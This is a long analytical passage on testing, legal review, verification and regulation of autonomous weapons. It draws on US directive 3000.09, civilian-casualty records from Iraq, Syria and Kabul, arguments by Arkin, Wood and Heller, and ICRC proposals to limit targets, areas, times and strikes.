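Simulation lets testers create millions of scenes, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage. It works well for finding errors and comparing versions of the software. Simulation gives weaker evidence that errors are absent, because simulated civilians do only what a programmer or an existing data set provides for. If 1% of real encounters are of a kind missing from the simulator, the software might get all of them wrong, so no number of simulated trials can rule out an overall error rate of 1%.

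### Updates and identical copies

Earlier test results may also no longer apply once the software changes. If an army retrains a weapon because the enemy has repainted its lorries, the new network can misclassify people whom the old one classified correctly. Strictly, the count of error-free trials used in the rule of three then restarts at zero.

Old test results keep some value after the software changes. Engineers can replay every recorded test scene through the new version overnight, and a small change will often leave most of its answers the same. But the recordings contain only situations that testers already know about. They also provide less independent evidence if engineers have repeatedly adjusted the software until it passed those tests.

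Some systems could keep learning during use, changing the numerical weights in their networks without a formal update. This might help them adapt to an enemy's disguises, but no tester would have examined the version that fires. Kwik thinks people often overstate this concern, because changing individual weights does not fundamentally alter how the software behaves. He still considers it valid, since small changes can accumulate and nobody may notice when the weapon needs another test. Freezing the software avoids this problem but leaves the weapon open to any trick the enemy discovers.

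Every copy of a weapon normally runs the same software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) warns that large numbers of weapons could therefore fail at the same time, and the Hungarian website Corvinák argues that armies should assess the combined risk of all the copies, not the risk of a single one. Because the software is shared, showing one scene to 1,000 drones tests it only once, though it may reveal a faulty camera on a few of them.

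Kwik's clothing error recurs in several platoons because they all use the same drones. Suppose 100 reusable drones each encounter ten people a day in such clothing and wrongly attack 0.5% of them, or five people a day in total. The drones will have wrongly attacked ten people if the army grounds them after two days, and 150 if it takes a month. An advantage of shared software is that one correction can repair the whole fleet once the army has noticed that something is wrong.

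### What an army learns after a strike

A destroyed tank usually leaves a wreck that a drone or satellite can photograph, and a tank that survives may start shooting again. This feedback is imperfect, since a good decoy can leave a convincing wreck, but an army that keeps missing real tanks will notice.

A military may never learn that it has killed civilians. Relatives may bury the dead before anyone investigates, bodies may lie under a collapsed building, and the military may record an unidentified man as a fighter. Even when it knows that civilians died, it may misunderstand why. US forces in Afghanistan, for example, thought that civilians they had mistaken for fighters had been killed as bystanders.

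Missing reports weaken the rule of three. Suppose an army carries out *n* strikes and would learn of a fraction *q* of those that were wrongful. If it hears of none, the upper limit for the share of wrongful strikes is not 3/*n* but

3/(*nq*)

After 1,000 strikes without a reported mistake, the upper limit on the rate of wrongful strikes is 0.3% if the army would learn of every one, and 3% if it would learn of one in ten. If it would learn of none, the 1,000 strikes provide no evidence about the rate.

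If a weapon has no data link, *q* falls towards zero. A weapon with a link could transmit its last image before impact, which would show what it aimed at, though not who was behind a wall. Without a link, the army depends on a second drone or on people who reach the site to learn what the weapon hit. In enemy territory, those people are usually on the enemy's side, as in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainians examined the wreckage after the strike.

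The delay matters as much as the loss of information. Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by how much damage it can do before someone corrects it. He compares a fully autonomous system to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns whether it worked only after coming home. A commander may not find out even afterward, because the only thing visible may be that the munition is gone.

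Kwik's remedy is to treat each deployment as a further test. Units would report unexpected behaviour, analysts would look for a pattern, and commanders elsewhere would receive a warning before using the same weapon. He accepts that this can prevent an accident from being repeated but cannot prevent the first one. He presents the scheme as good practice, not something the law clearly requires.

### Legal reviews and Directive 3000.09

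Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can hardly determine this for an autonomous weapon without test results, but the article does not prescribe any tests or set an acceptable error rate, and states do not have to publish their reviews.

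According to Kwik, relatively few states carry out such reviews, and states often treat them as a single check just before adoption. Britain, however, reviews a weapon at several stages of procurement, and Belgium reviews it again if relevant new information emerges. Belgium's approach suits software better, since the most important information may emerge after the weapon enters service.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has its own policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires legal reviews and "realistic" tests against opponents who adapt. The armed services must also monitor a weapon after fielding it and retest it when its software or surroundings change significantly.

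Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures triggers a new review. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to defend bases, ships or vehicles. The directive does not cover mines.

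The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes both force against the wrong person or object and unacceptable collateral damage, so testers who followed it would have to examine harm to bystanders as well as false positives. The goal is to reduce such events to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive gives no number. One Pentagon office must oversee research into minimum standards of reliability, so the drafters evidently knew that such standards were missing.

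The directive also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, which makes sense because engineers may need to correct a dangerous error within days. But after each correction, testers must check that the weapon's critical safety features still work, and they must use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. Those tools are the least likely to reveal a rare error that depends on how real civilians behave.

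The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, but a service may find it easier to do that work badly when fewer senior officials are checking. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

Outsiders know little about how the review process works in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who later worked on the 2023 revision, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).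 Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is understandable, but it prevents the public from judging how demanding the reviews are.

### American testing capacity in 2026

As of March, the directive had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions.

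Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon proposed to cut the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds. Under the 2023 directive, this office develops standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether weapons have met the standards. The armed services would still conduct many tests themselves, but there would be fewer people to check tests run by organisations that want the weapon.

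The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, approved in June, would give the office more to do. It would write the review process into law, set criteria for tests and require weapons to record how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the missing feedback, though only for incidents that somebody notices. Liang called the bill's prospects uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

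The department is also trying to field these weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for uncrewed weapons should reach initial capability by October 2027. Its mission is to build affordable systems quickly and in large numbers. The milestones she lists concern careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, not testing. A one-page memo is weak evidence that testing is being neglected, but if Congress accepted the cut, the testing office would have to assess more weapons with a much smaller budget.

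Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That trust is reasonable for hit rates, since soldiers whose weapons miss may die. It is less reassuring for wrongful attacks, which an army can commit without noticing and which often do not put it at a disadvantage on the battlefield.

### Checking what other states do

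A state tests its own weapon to learn how it behaves. In verification, one state checks whether another keeps to agreed limits. Testers have the source code, the training data and as many copies of the weapon as they need. Foreign inspectors may have none of these, and the state they are inspecting may want to mislead them.

Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval. The same airframe, camera and computer can work either way, and a technician can change the software after the inspection. Physical limits are easier to check. Inspectors can measure a warhead, and a vehicle without a suitable sensor cannot search for people, whatever software it runs.

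Sharing the software would help but would also let a rival design patterns that deceive it. A state could instead deposit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software that reveals nothing useful about it. If investigators later recovered a module from a wreck, they could check whether its software matched the fingerprint. A match would show that this weapon ran a declared version, but other weapons could still run different software.

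Limits on autonomous weapons can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. States already accept the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants without giving foreign inspectors access to their targeting decisions. But a state that doubts its rivals' compliance has less reason to accept a burdensome limit itself, and even excellent tests of its own weapons will not remove that doubt.

### How engineers certify aircraft and cars

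People trust airliners for reasons that go beyond thousands of trials without a failure. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Manufacturers instead analyse how each part could fail and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Engineers also check the software against a precise description of what it should do.

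These methods would work for parts of an autonomous weapon. Engineers could certify a timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour, or a system that keeps it inside a boundary. The same methods work poorly for recognising civilians. Nobody can precisely describe every civilian in terms of pixels, and two networks that learned from similar images are likely to make the same mistakes, so one is a poor backup for the other.

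Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they also rely on neural networks to recognise people. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is at least that safe. A large fleet can cover this distance in ordinary service, on roads that change little from month to month. Crashes rarely go unnoticed, because victims, police and insurers report them. Kwik adds that road authorities can make driving more predictable with clear signs, whereas an enemy tries to make a battlefield less predictable.

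Armies could still introduce the software gradually. They could first run it on drones that people control, without letting it fire, and record each time it would have attacked someone the operator spared. This would provide data from thousands of real encounters under fire, which no test range can offer, and reveal many errors before they killed anyone. The records would miss any case in which the software and the operator made the same mistake about the same person.

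### Predicting one mission

A commander does not need to know how a weapon would behave everywhere. Wood defends anti-tank weapons that react to farm machinery on this basis. Scharre similarly argues that control depends on predicting how a system will behave where it is used and being able to correct it when it fails.

Knowledge of the place where a weapon will be used can replace very many trials. Suppose a commander has good evidence that there is at most a 1% chance of any protected person being within the weapon's reach during a one-hour mission at sea. The chance that the weapon wrongly attacks such a person is then also at most 1%, even if its software has never been tested on civilians. If he instead expects it to encounter 50 civilians in a town, he needs an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per civilian to keep the chance of any wrongful attack below 5%, and such a rate is again difficult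 to show by testing.

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so such a ban needs a threshold, which nobody has set. They propose weighing unpredictability together with the harm it could cause, and would accept a highly unpredictable component if its effects were negligible. They also want assessors to consider the quality of the evidence for each probability. By that standard, an error rate of 0.1% measured in a desert should be treated as weak evidence of the error rate in a city.

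Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, agrees that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gives the close-in gun as an example. But she thinks that how much predictability is enough depends on who decides and on their military objectives. She calls for tests that measure factors relevant to humanitarian law, which would make it harder for a developer to present a high hit rate as proof of safety.

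Knowing what a weapon will do is not enough to predict whom it will harm. Engineers know almost exactly how much weight sets off a landmine, but they cannot know whether a soldier or a child will step on it ten years later. Even when a weapon's designers understand it perfectly, its user cannot foresee its victims without knowing who will come within its reach and how long it will stay active.

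## Comparison with human soldiers and the option not to fire

The best argument that sparing civilians is easier than hitting targets is that a weapon can't attack anyone by mistake if it doesn't fire. An engineer who only had to spare civilians could leave it switched off.

It is hard to build a weapon that both hits fighters and spares civilians, though either is easy alone, since a weapon that never fires spares every civilian and one that attacks everyone within reach hits every fighter among them. Holding fire is nearly always lawful, unlike attacking everyone, so designers can make it the default when the software cannot identify a target with confidence. If commanders will accept fewer hits, designers can require as much certainty as they like before the weapon fires. Defenders of autonomous weapons add that a machine can be more cautious than a soldier because it has no life to lose.

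### What caution buys

In the example of the town with 100 fighters, raising the threshold cut the number of civilians wrongly flagged from 990 to 2, or by 99.8%. It also cut the number of fighters flagged from 90 to 16, or by 82%. Many armies would not accept losing that many targets, but the change still protects civilians more than it hampers the attacker, because the software scores most civilians below most fighters.

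Caution helps much less when the software cannot tell the two groups apart. In the earlier example of a trench where 30 of 100 soldiers are incapacitated, a weapon that recognises only uniforms cannot spare more of the wounded without also sparing lawful targets at the same rate.

An autonomous weapon can hold fire in cases of doubt only if its data give a reason for doubt. An image of an intact roof may give none, even when a family is underneath.

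Holding fire can also lead to civilian deaths, for example if the weapon waits while a rocket launcher is about to fire on a city.

### Arkin's case for machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it does not need to fire before a target has been identified, and a commander can sacrifice it. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin expected robots to have better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information faster. He thought they might also report misconduct by the soldiers beside them.

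His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. This is good evidence that anger and grief make soldiers behave worse, but the survey did not measure how often soldiers shoot civilians, so it provides no figure to compare with a machine's false-positive rate.

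Shootings at checkpoints are better evidence for the point about self-protection. Lewis and Ilachinski report that US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing, at checkpoints and from convoys, on people and vehicles that seemed threatening. Troops tended to fire at distances far greater than self-defence required. Casualties dropped significantly after commanders changed the procedures.

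A robot could wait longer than a soldier before firing. If a car approaches at 10 metres a second, a robot that waits until the car is 20 metres away gives the driver eight more seconds to react than a soldier who fires at 100 metres. A few seconds can be enough to avoid a shooting. In one case that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, a driver did not respond to several warnings, but a soldier noticed that it was hazy and fired a second flare instead of shooting. The driver saw the flare and stopped.

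This advantage shrinks if people are standing behind the robot, because it then has to protect them. Also, not all the checkpoint deaths were due to fear. Some drivers took the soldiers' green warning lasers as a signal to go, and would presumably have misread the same laser on a robot.

A machine does not seek revenge, but it will carry out an attack for someone who does if that person sets its target profile. A soldier can refuse an order to treat every man in a village as an enemy. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to his proposal, though he thinks all of them have good answers.

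Arkin did not claim that such robots were ready. His own prototype had run only in simulation, and he named distinguishing targets and recognising fighters who are hors de combat as unsolved problems. He expected success "not soon and not easily", first in narrow situations in wars between states, and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. His argument that a robot might spare a surrendering soldier more reliably than a frightened human would therefore assumes that engineers will solve the recognition problems that make sparing people difficult.

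### How people cause civilian deaths

Fear for one's own life cannot explain most mistakes made from the air, because the people who choose the targets are often far away. In December 2021 the New York Times published Azmat Khan's review of the US military's confidential assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. Khan analysed 216 cases that the military had accepted as credible, some of which had more than one cause. The Times also visited the sites of nearly 100 reported incidents.

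| Cause | Military records | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failing to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Civilians entering the area after the weapon was fired | Over half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |

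The military's 4% is almost certainly too low. In the 1,311 assessments the Times obtained, investigators visited only one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases. Larry Lewis and a colleague warned in 2018 that the military would undercount misidentifications where it had few troops on the ground. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute about half of the incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. US forces had many more troops on the ground there, and the incidents included ground operations as well as air strikes.

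A machine that flew the same missions with the same cameras and never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented at most about a third of the casualties at the sites the Times visited. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in far more of them. Some of the undetected civilians were visible in the footage, and software, which does not tire, might have detected them. Others were indoors or under awnings, where even a calmer observer or a better classifier could not have seen them.

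At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. One planned strike in Mosul, on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters, killed 16 people in three civilian homes and left three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched. Khan attributes many such errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Arkin argues that robots need not have this bias.

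### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

During the American evacuation of Kabul, a US military team in Qatar was looking for people planning to attack the airport. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the team wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a possible threat and followed his car around the city. The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours. Ahmadi loaded water containers, which the observers mistook for explosives, and drove home, where a drone fired on the car. The strike killed Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five younger children, the youngest of them two years old, according to CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war.

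The Pentagon first said it had hit a car carrying explosives. It acknowledged the mistake a week after a New York Times investigation of video evidence challenged this account (Cooper and Schmitt, 2021). The air force's inspector general, Sami Said, later attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" but found no violation of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check his reasoning. In his published findings, he describes human errors and does not blame AI.

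Ordinary behaviour can come to look like proof. Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that a driver is a bomber. They see him do five ordinary things, such as stopping at an office or loading containers, and treat each as twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. The odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and their estimate rises to 78%. If aid workers do these things just as often as bombers, it should have stayed at 10%. Software would make the same error if its training data contained many bombers loading cars and few aid workers doing so.

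The team in Qatar was in no danger from the car and feared for the people at the airport, so using a machine with no need to protect itself would have changed little. Stars and Stripes (2021) lists the heightened threat among the causes Said identified. If a mistaken strike would kill ten people and a real car bomb would kill a hundred, the firing rule, counting lives alone, favours striking once the chance of a bomb exceeds about 9%. A commander who programmed an autonomous weapon with these values would be setting it to fire on very weak evidence.

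Software might have helped in the last minutes before the strike. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's review found signs of a child in the footage from two minutes before the strike, which would probably have been enough time to call it off. But Said had weeks to study the footage and the team had hours, and the signs reviewers find when they know a child died may be too faint for a detector to flag.

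### Would commanders accept a weapon that seldom fires?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Arkin's standard is that robots should follow the law better than people do "without mission performance erosion", meaning without doing the military job any worse. A weapon that finds 16 of every 100 fighters would fail that standard, no matter how few civilians it attacked.

American records suggest armies often put other needs ahead of sparing civilians. In Mosul in 2016, a bomb aimed at one car hit three and killed three civilians, partly because the official who approved the strike was saving more precise weapons for other attacks. Before some strikes, analysts scanned the area for civilians for as little as 11 seconds. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said they lowered its threshold on days without enough targets.

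A strict limit does not necessarily help, because people can change the estimate instead. In 2015 American planners prepared a night attack for the Dutch air force to carry out on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The Dutch accepted only strikes with no expected civilian deaths. The planners changed the munitions until their model predicted none, although people were living in apartment buildings nearby. They did not know that displaced families were also living in abandoned houses in the industrial zone. The explosives in the factory blew up, and a military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians died. Planners under pressure could likewise keep an autonomous weapon's threshold but widen its target profile or assume that fewer civilians were present.

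Commanders sometimes accept fewer attacks. American and allied commanders in Afghanistan restricted air strikes after civilian deaths became what one of them called a "toxic" issue that threatened the campaign. In Mosul, operators twice aborted an attack because civilians had entered the area, then fired and killed a man pushing a cart. Armies seem to show restraint most readily when civilian deaths harm their own war effort. If nobody reported an autonomous weapon's mistakes, its users would face less of that pressure.

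### Wood's command centre

Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that even a weapon that makes many mistakes may sometimes be the one the law requires. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Most people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are usually civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in the office building next door. He assumes the centre is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

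The attacker has a guided bomb and the armed quadcopter mentioned earlier, which recognises combat dress well but can mistake a broom for a rifle. The bomb would kill everyone inside and might harm some of the office workers. The quadcopter would kill every soldier and wrongly shoot three to five civilians.

If the drone shoots four of the eight civilians, its false-positive rate is 50%, which is terrible for a classifier, but the bomb's equivalent rate for the people in the building is 100%. Wood concludes that it would be illegal to use the bomb and that the army would have to use the drone, because attackers must choose the means that minimise civilian harm. He allows an exception if the army needs to keep the drone for another mission.

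One objection is that the bomb kills a secretary because she is near a military objective, while the drone selects her as its target and shoots her. The law bans making civilians the object of attack.

Wood replies by asking who breaks the law, and when. At launch, the attacker directs the drone at the command centre, which is a lawful target. If launching the drone were unlawful because it cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, dropping the bomb would be worse, because a bomb cannot tell them apart at all. When the drone later shoots the secretary, nobody is making a decision. Wood argues that a machine cannot commit an "attack" in the legal sense, because it only carries out a process that a person started. With either weapon, the attacker intends to destroy the command centre and knows that some civilians will die.

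The reply is persuasive for this building, because it would be odd for the law to require killing eight civilians instead of four just because the drone had aimed at the four. But the argument works only because the whole building is a single military objective that the attacker could lawfully bomb. If the same soldiers and civilians were scattered along a street, the attacker could not call the street the target and treat each civilian the drone selected as incidental harm.

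In the same example, Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier by recognising combat dress. A bomb kills or wounds people all at once, before anyone can surrender, but a drone that goes from room to room will meet soldiers who have raised their hands or whom it has already wounded. Wood accepts that autonomous weapons generally need some way to recognise such people. If the drone lacks one, it may be better than the bomb for the secretaries but still unlawful because of how it treats the soldiers.

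### Better than what?

While Wood compares the drone with a bomb, Heller compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. He insists that the comparison be with real soldiers, who suffer from stress, fear and prejudice, rather than the clear-headed ones critics imagine. He is right that a weapon need not be perfect to be an improvement. But soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law would let them kill. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan let a girl herding goats walk around them while she reported their position to the Taliban by radio. A weapon that attacked every lawful target might have killed her. Heller answers that compassion is irrelevant to whether a soldier obeys the law, and that anger and stress do far more harm than compassion does good. He may be right about the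 second point, but no published figures compare that harm with that good.

An army could also replace the average soldier with a remotely controlled robot. Like an autonomous weapon, the robot has no life to lose, and software can warn its operator about civilians without choosing any targets. The army can therefore get much of what Arkin promises while a person still approves each attack.

Suppose software wrongly flags 10% of civilians and a careful reviewer approves one in five of these mistakes. The combined false-positive rate falls to 2%, and the number of civilians in the town wrongly selected for attack falls from 990 to 198. If the reviewer also approves nine in ten of the real targets the software flags, the true-positive rate falls only from 90% to 81%. A reviewer who approves nearly everything adds almost no protection. Supervision also needs a working radio link or cable, and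 jamming is one reason armies want autonomy. Devitt suggests that a drone that loses its links may no longer have enough evidence to justify an attack and may have to withdraw. If the enemy jams every signal, the only options may be an autonomous attack or no attack.

Comparing the drone with not attacking can reverse the result for civilians. Suppose Wood's command centre has 30 civilians inside and the drone wrongly shoots half of those it meets. The bomb would kill 30, which is over Wood's limit of 20, so the attacker could not use it. The drone would kill 15, so the attacker could use it. The drone saves 15 civilians compared with the bomb, but without the drone there would have been no attack and all 30 would have lived.

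Lewis told the Times that something like this had already happened with precise missiles. He said the military uses them "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", not to reduce the risk to civilians. Heller considers the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons to be that democracies may find it easier to go to war if the weapons reduce casualties among their own soldiers and among civilians. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

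## Limiting targets, places and times

Engineers can build a weapon that never aims at soldiers, even if they cannot build software that reliably recognises when a soldier is surrendering. Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons rely on limits of this kind. A weapon that may attack only certain objects, in certain places and for a short time, encounters fewer people it would fail to recognise as protected.

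The ICRC has called for binding limits since 2021. In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning only those autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It would allow all others to attack only military equipment, away from civilians, and within limits on time, area and number of strikes. Where feasible, a person would watch the weapon and be able to stop it.

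### Only military equipment

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These objects rarely change status between the weapon's activation and its impact. The ICRC contrasts them with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but is back in ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes.

This limit removes the need to determine what a van is being used for, which even a perfect detector cannot do. It also makes recognition easier. According to the ICRC, a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

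But limiting targets to objects that are "military by nature" does not improve the software. An anti-tank munition that mistakes excavators for tanks will still do so, because the limit only restricts what the commander may aim at. The category also has exceptions, such as the armoured personnel carriers that some armies use as ambulances. The law protects these, although they have the same hull as the carriers that take troops to the front.

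This limit would also make autonomous weapons less useful militarily, because both sides in Ukraine move troops in civilian vans, which the weapons would have to ignore. If vans became safer than armoured carriers, armies might use more of them, and pilots of ordinary drones might then become more suspicious of every van.

### Only places without civilians

Keeping the weapon away from civilians protects them more than any other limit. Where no civilians are present, the software cannot misclassify one as a fighter and the blast cannot kill a bystander. This limit therefore addresses both base rates and collateral damage, however accurate the classifier is.

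Limiting targets, places and times does not protect fighters who are hors de combat (out of the fight). The law protects sailors who have abandoned a sinking ship, for example, but a second munition aimed at the hull can kill them in the lifeboats beside it.

Civilians can also be present on or above the open sea. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made that mistake, but it happened over water, where one might expect few civilians.

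The difficulty is greater on land. A commander who detects nobody in an area cannot be sure that it is empty. The planners of the Hawija strike did not know that displaced families had moved into abandoned houses nearby.

People may also arrive later. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

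This is about 10% for a one-hour mission and 59% for nine hours, the longest the Harpy NG can stay in the air. Real arrivals are less regular. Shelling can send a whole village down the same road at once, so an area that has been quiet for a week may fill within minutes.

Harm can also spread beyond the area. The ICRC counts indirect effects in the proportionality judgement if the attacker could reasonably foresee them, however distant or delayed. For example, fuel from a sunken warship might take days to reach a coast where people fish.

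The longest record of rules for keeping civilians and weapons apart is for landmines. A 1996 protocol included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states found these measures insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. This is a reason for caution about relying on fences, but mines are an especially hard case. Many stay active for years after the soldiers who laid them have left, while a loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours.

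### Less time, less ground, fewer strikes

A short mission gives the situation less time to change after the commander assesses it. A small area is easier to check beforehand. These limits reduce the number of civilians a weapon encounters, but also the number of targets. If the weapon searches half of an evenly mixed town, it wrongly flags half as many civilians and finds half as many fighters, so its precision stays the same.

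Limiting a weapon to a small area helps because a commander can know that area better. In an afternoon, he can find out a good deal about one square kilometre and then choose one with enemy tanks and no houses, but he could not do this for a hundred square kilometres.

Shrinking the area where a weapon may attack reduces the number of people who enter it less than the number already inside, because people enter across the boundary, which shrinks more slowly than the area. A square ten kilometres across covers 100 square kilometres and has a boundary of 40 kilometres. A square one kilometre across has a hundredth of the area but a tenth of the boundary. However, a few drones might be able to watch the smaller square's four-kilometre boundary.

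Limiting the number of strikes addresses a different danger, repeated errors. The software in the earlier example classifies 200 farm workers in identical overalls alike. If it mistook them all for fighters, a reusable weapon might attack all 200, but one limited to three strikes could attack only three times before someone had to reactivate it. The limit would have to cover the whole operation, because a hundred drones with three strikes each could still attack 300 times.

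The ICRC's position paper gives no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. States have agreed on numerical limits on weapons before. A 1907 convention banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. A treaty could set different limits for each type of weapon, since the same numbers would hardly suit both a naval gun and a loitering munition.

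### A supervisor who can abort

A human supervisor can respond to things the designers did not foresee, and may recognise toy guns, a surrender or a family on the road when the software does not. The ICRC wants users to be able to watch an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. It also argues that if another feasible weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use that one. On this reading, a commander who chooses a weapon too fast to supervise can't use its speed as an excuse for not supervising it.

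Supervision adds little when the operator sees only the weapon's camera feed, which can't show people under a roof. Supervision also takes time. If a munition's dive lasts ten seconds and the operator needs six to notice a newcomer and send the abort command, the munition has four seconds to turn away. An operator watching 20 munitions may not notice the newcomer at all.

Jamming can cut the supervisor off from the weapon altogether. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer reduces wrongful attacks from 10% of civilians to 2%, and rightful attacks from 90% of fighters to 81%. Suppose the enemy jams the link in half of all encounters.

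| What the weapon does without a link | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks anyway | 85.5% | 6% |
| Holds fire | 40.5% | 1% |

Holding fire protects civilians even better than constant supervision, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. The real loss of targets could be larger than the table shows, because an enemy will put jammers where its troops are. Since armies want autonomy partly to overcome jamming, they have a strong reason to choose the option in the first row.

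The ICRC's proposal allows that choice. It requires supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where supervision is not feasible, a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. If that mechanism is a timer set for an hour, it does not protect a family who arrive after 20 minutes.

### A ban on targeting people

For the expert text that states discussed in September 2026, the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The proposed ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person in some other way, such as one that uses a camera to detect uniforms.

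Such a ban would remove most of the hardest recognition tasks. The software would not have to tell a lookout from a man phoning his sister, or an unconscious soldier from a sleeping one, because it could not target any of them. People inside or near a vehicle would still be at risk. The 1997 treaty likewise does not ban anti-vehicle mines, although a bus can set one off.

It would be unclear whether the ban covers some weapons. Russian troops have ridden into attacks on motorcycles, and a target profile for a motorcycle with a rider arguably represents a person, but a state could claim that it represents a vehicle. Combining the ban with the limit to military equipment would settle most such cases, because few motorcycles are military by nature.

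In addition to the risk of error in battle, the ICRC warns that police forces could adopt autonomous weapons, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals could acquire them. It also argues that bans work best before a weapon is in use, citing the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. That argument is weaker if the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar took place, because drones would then already have attacked soldiers autonomously.

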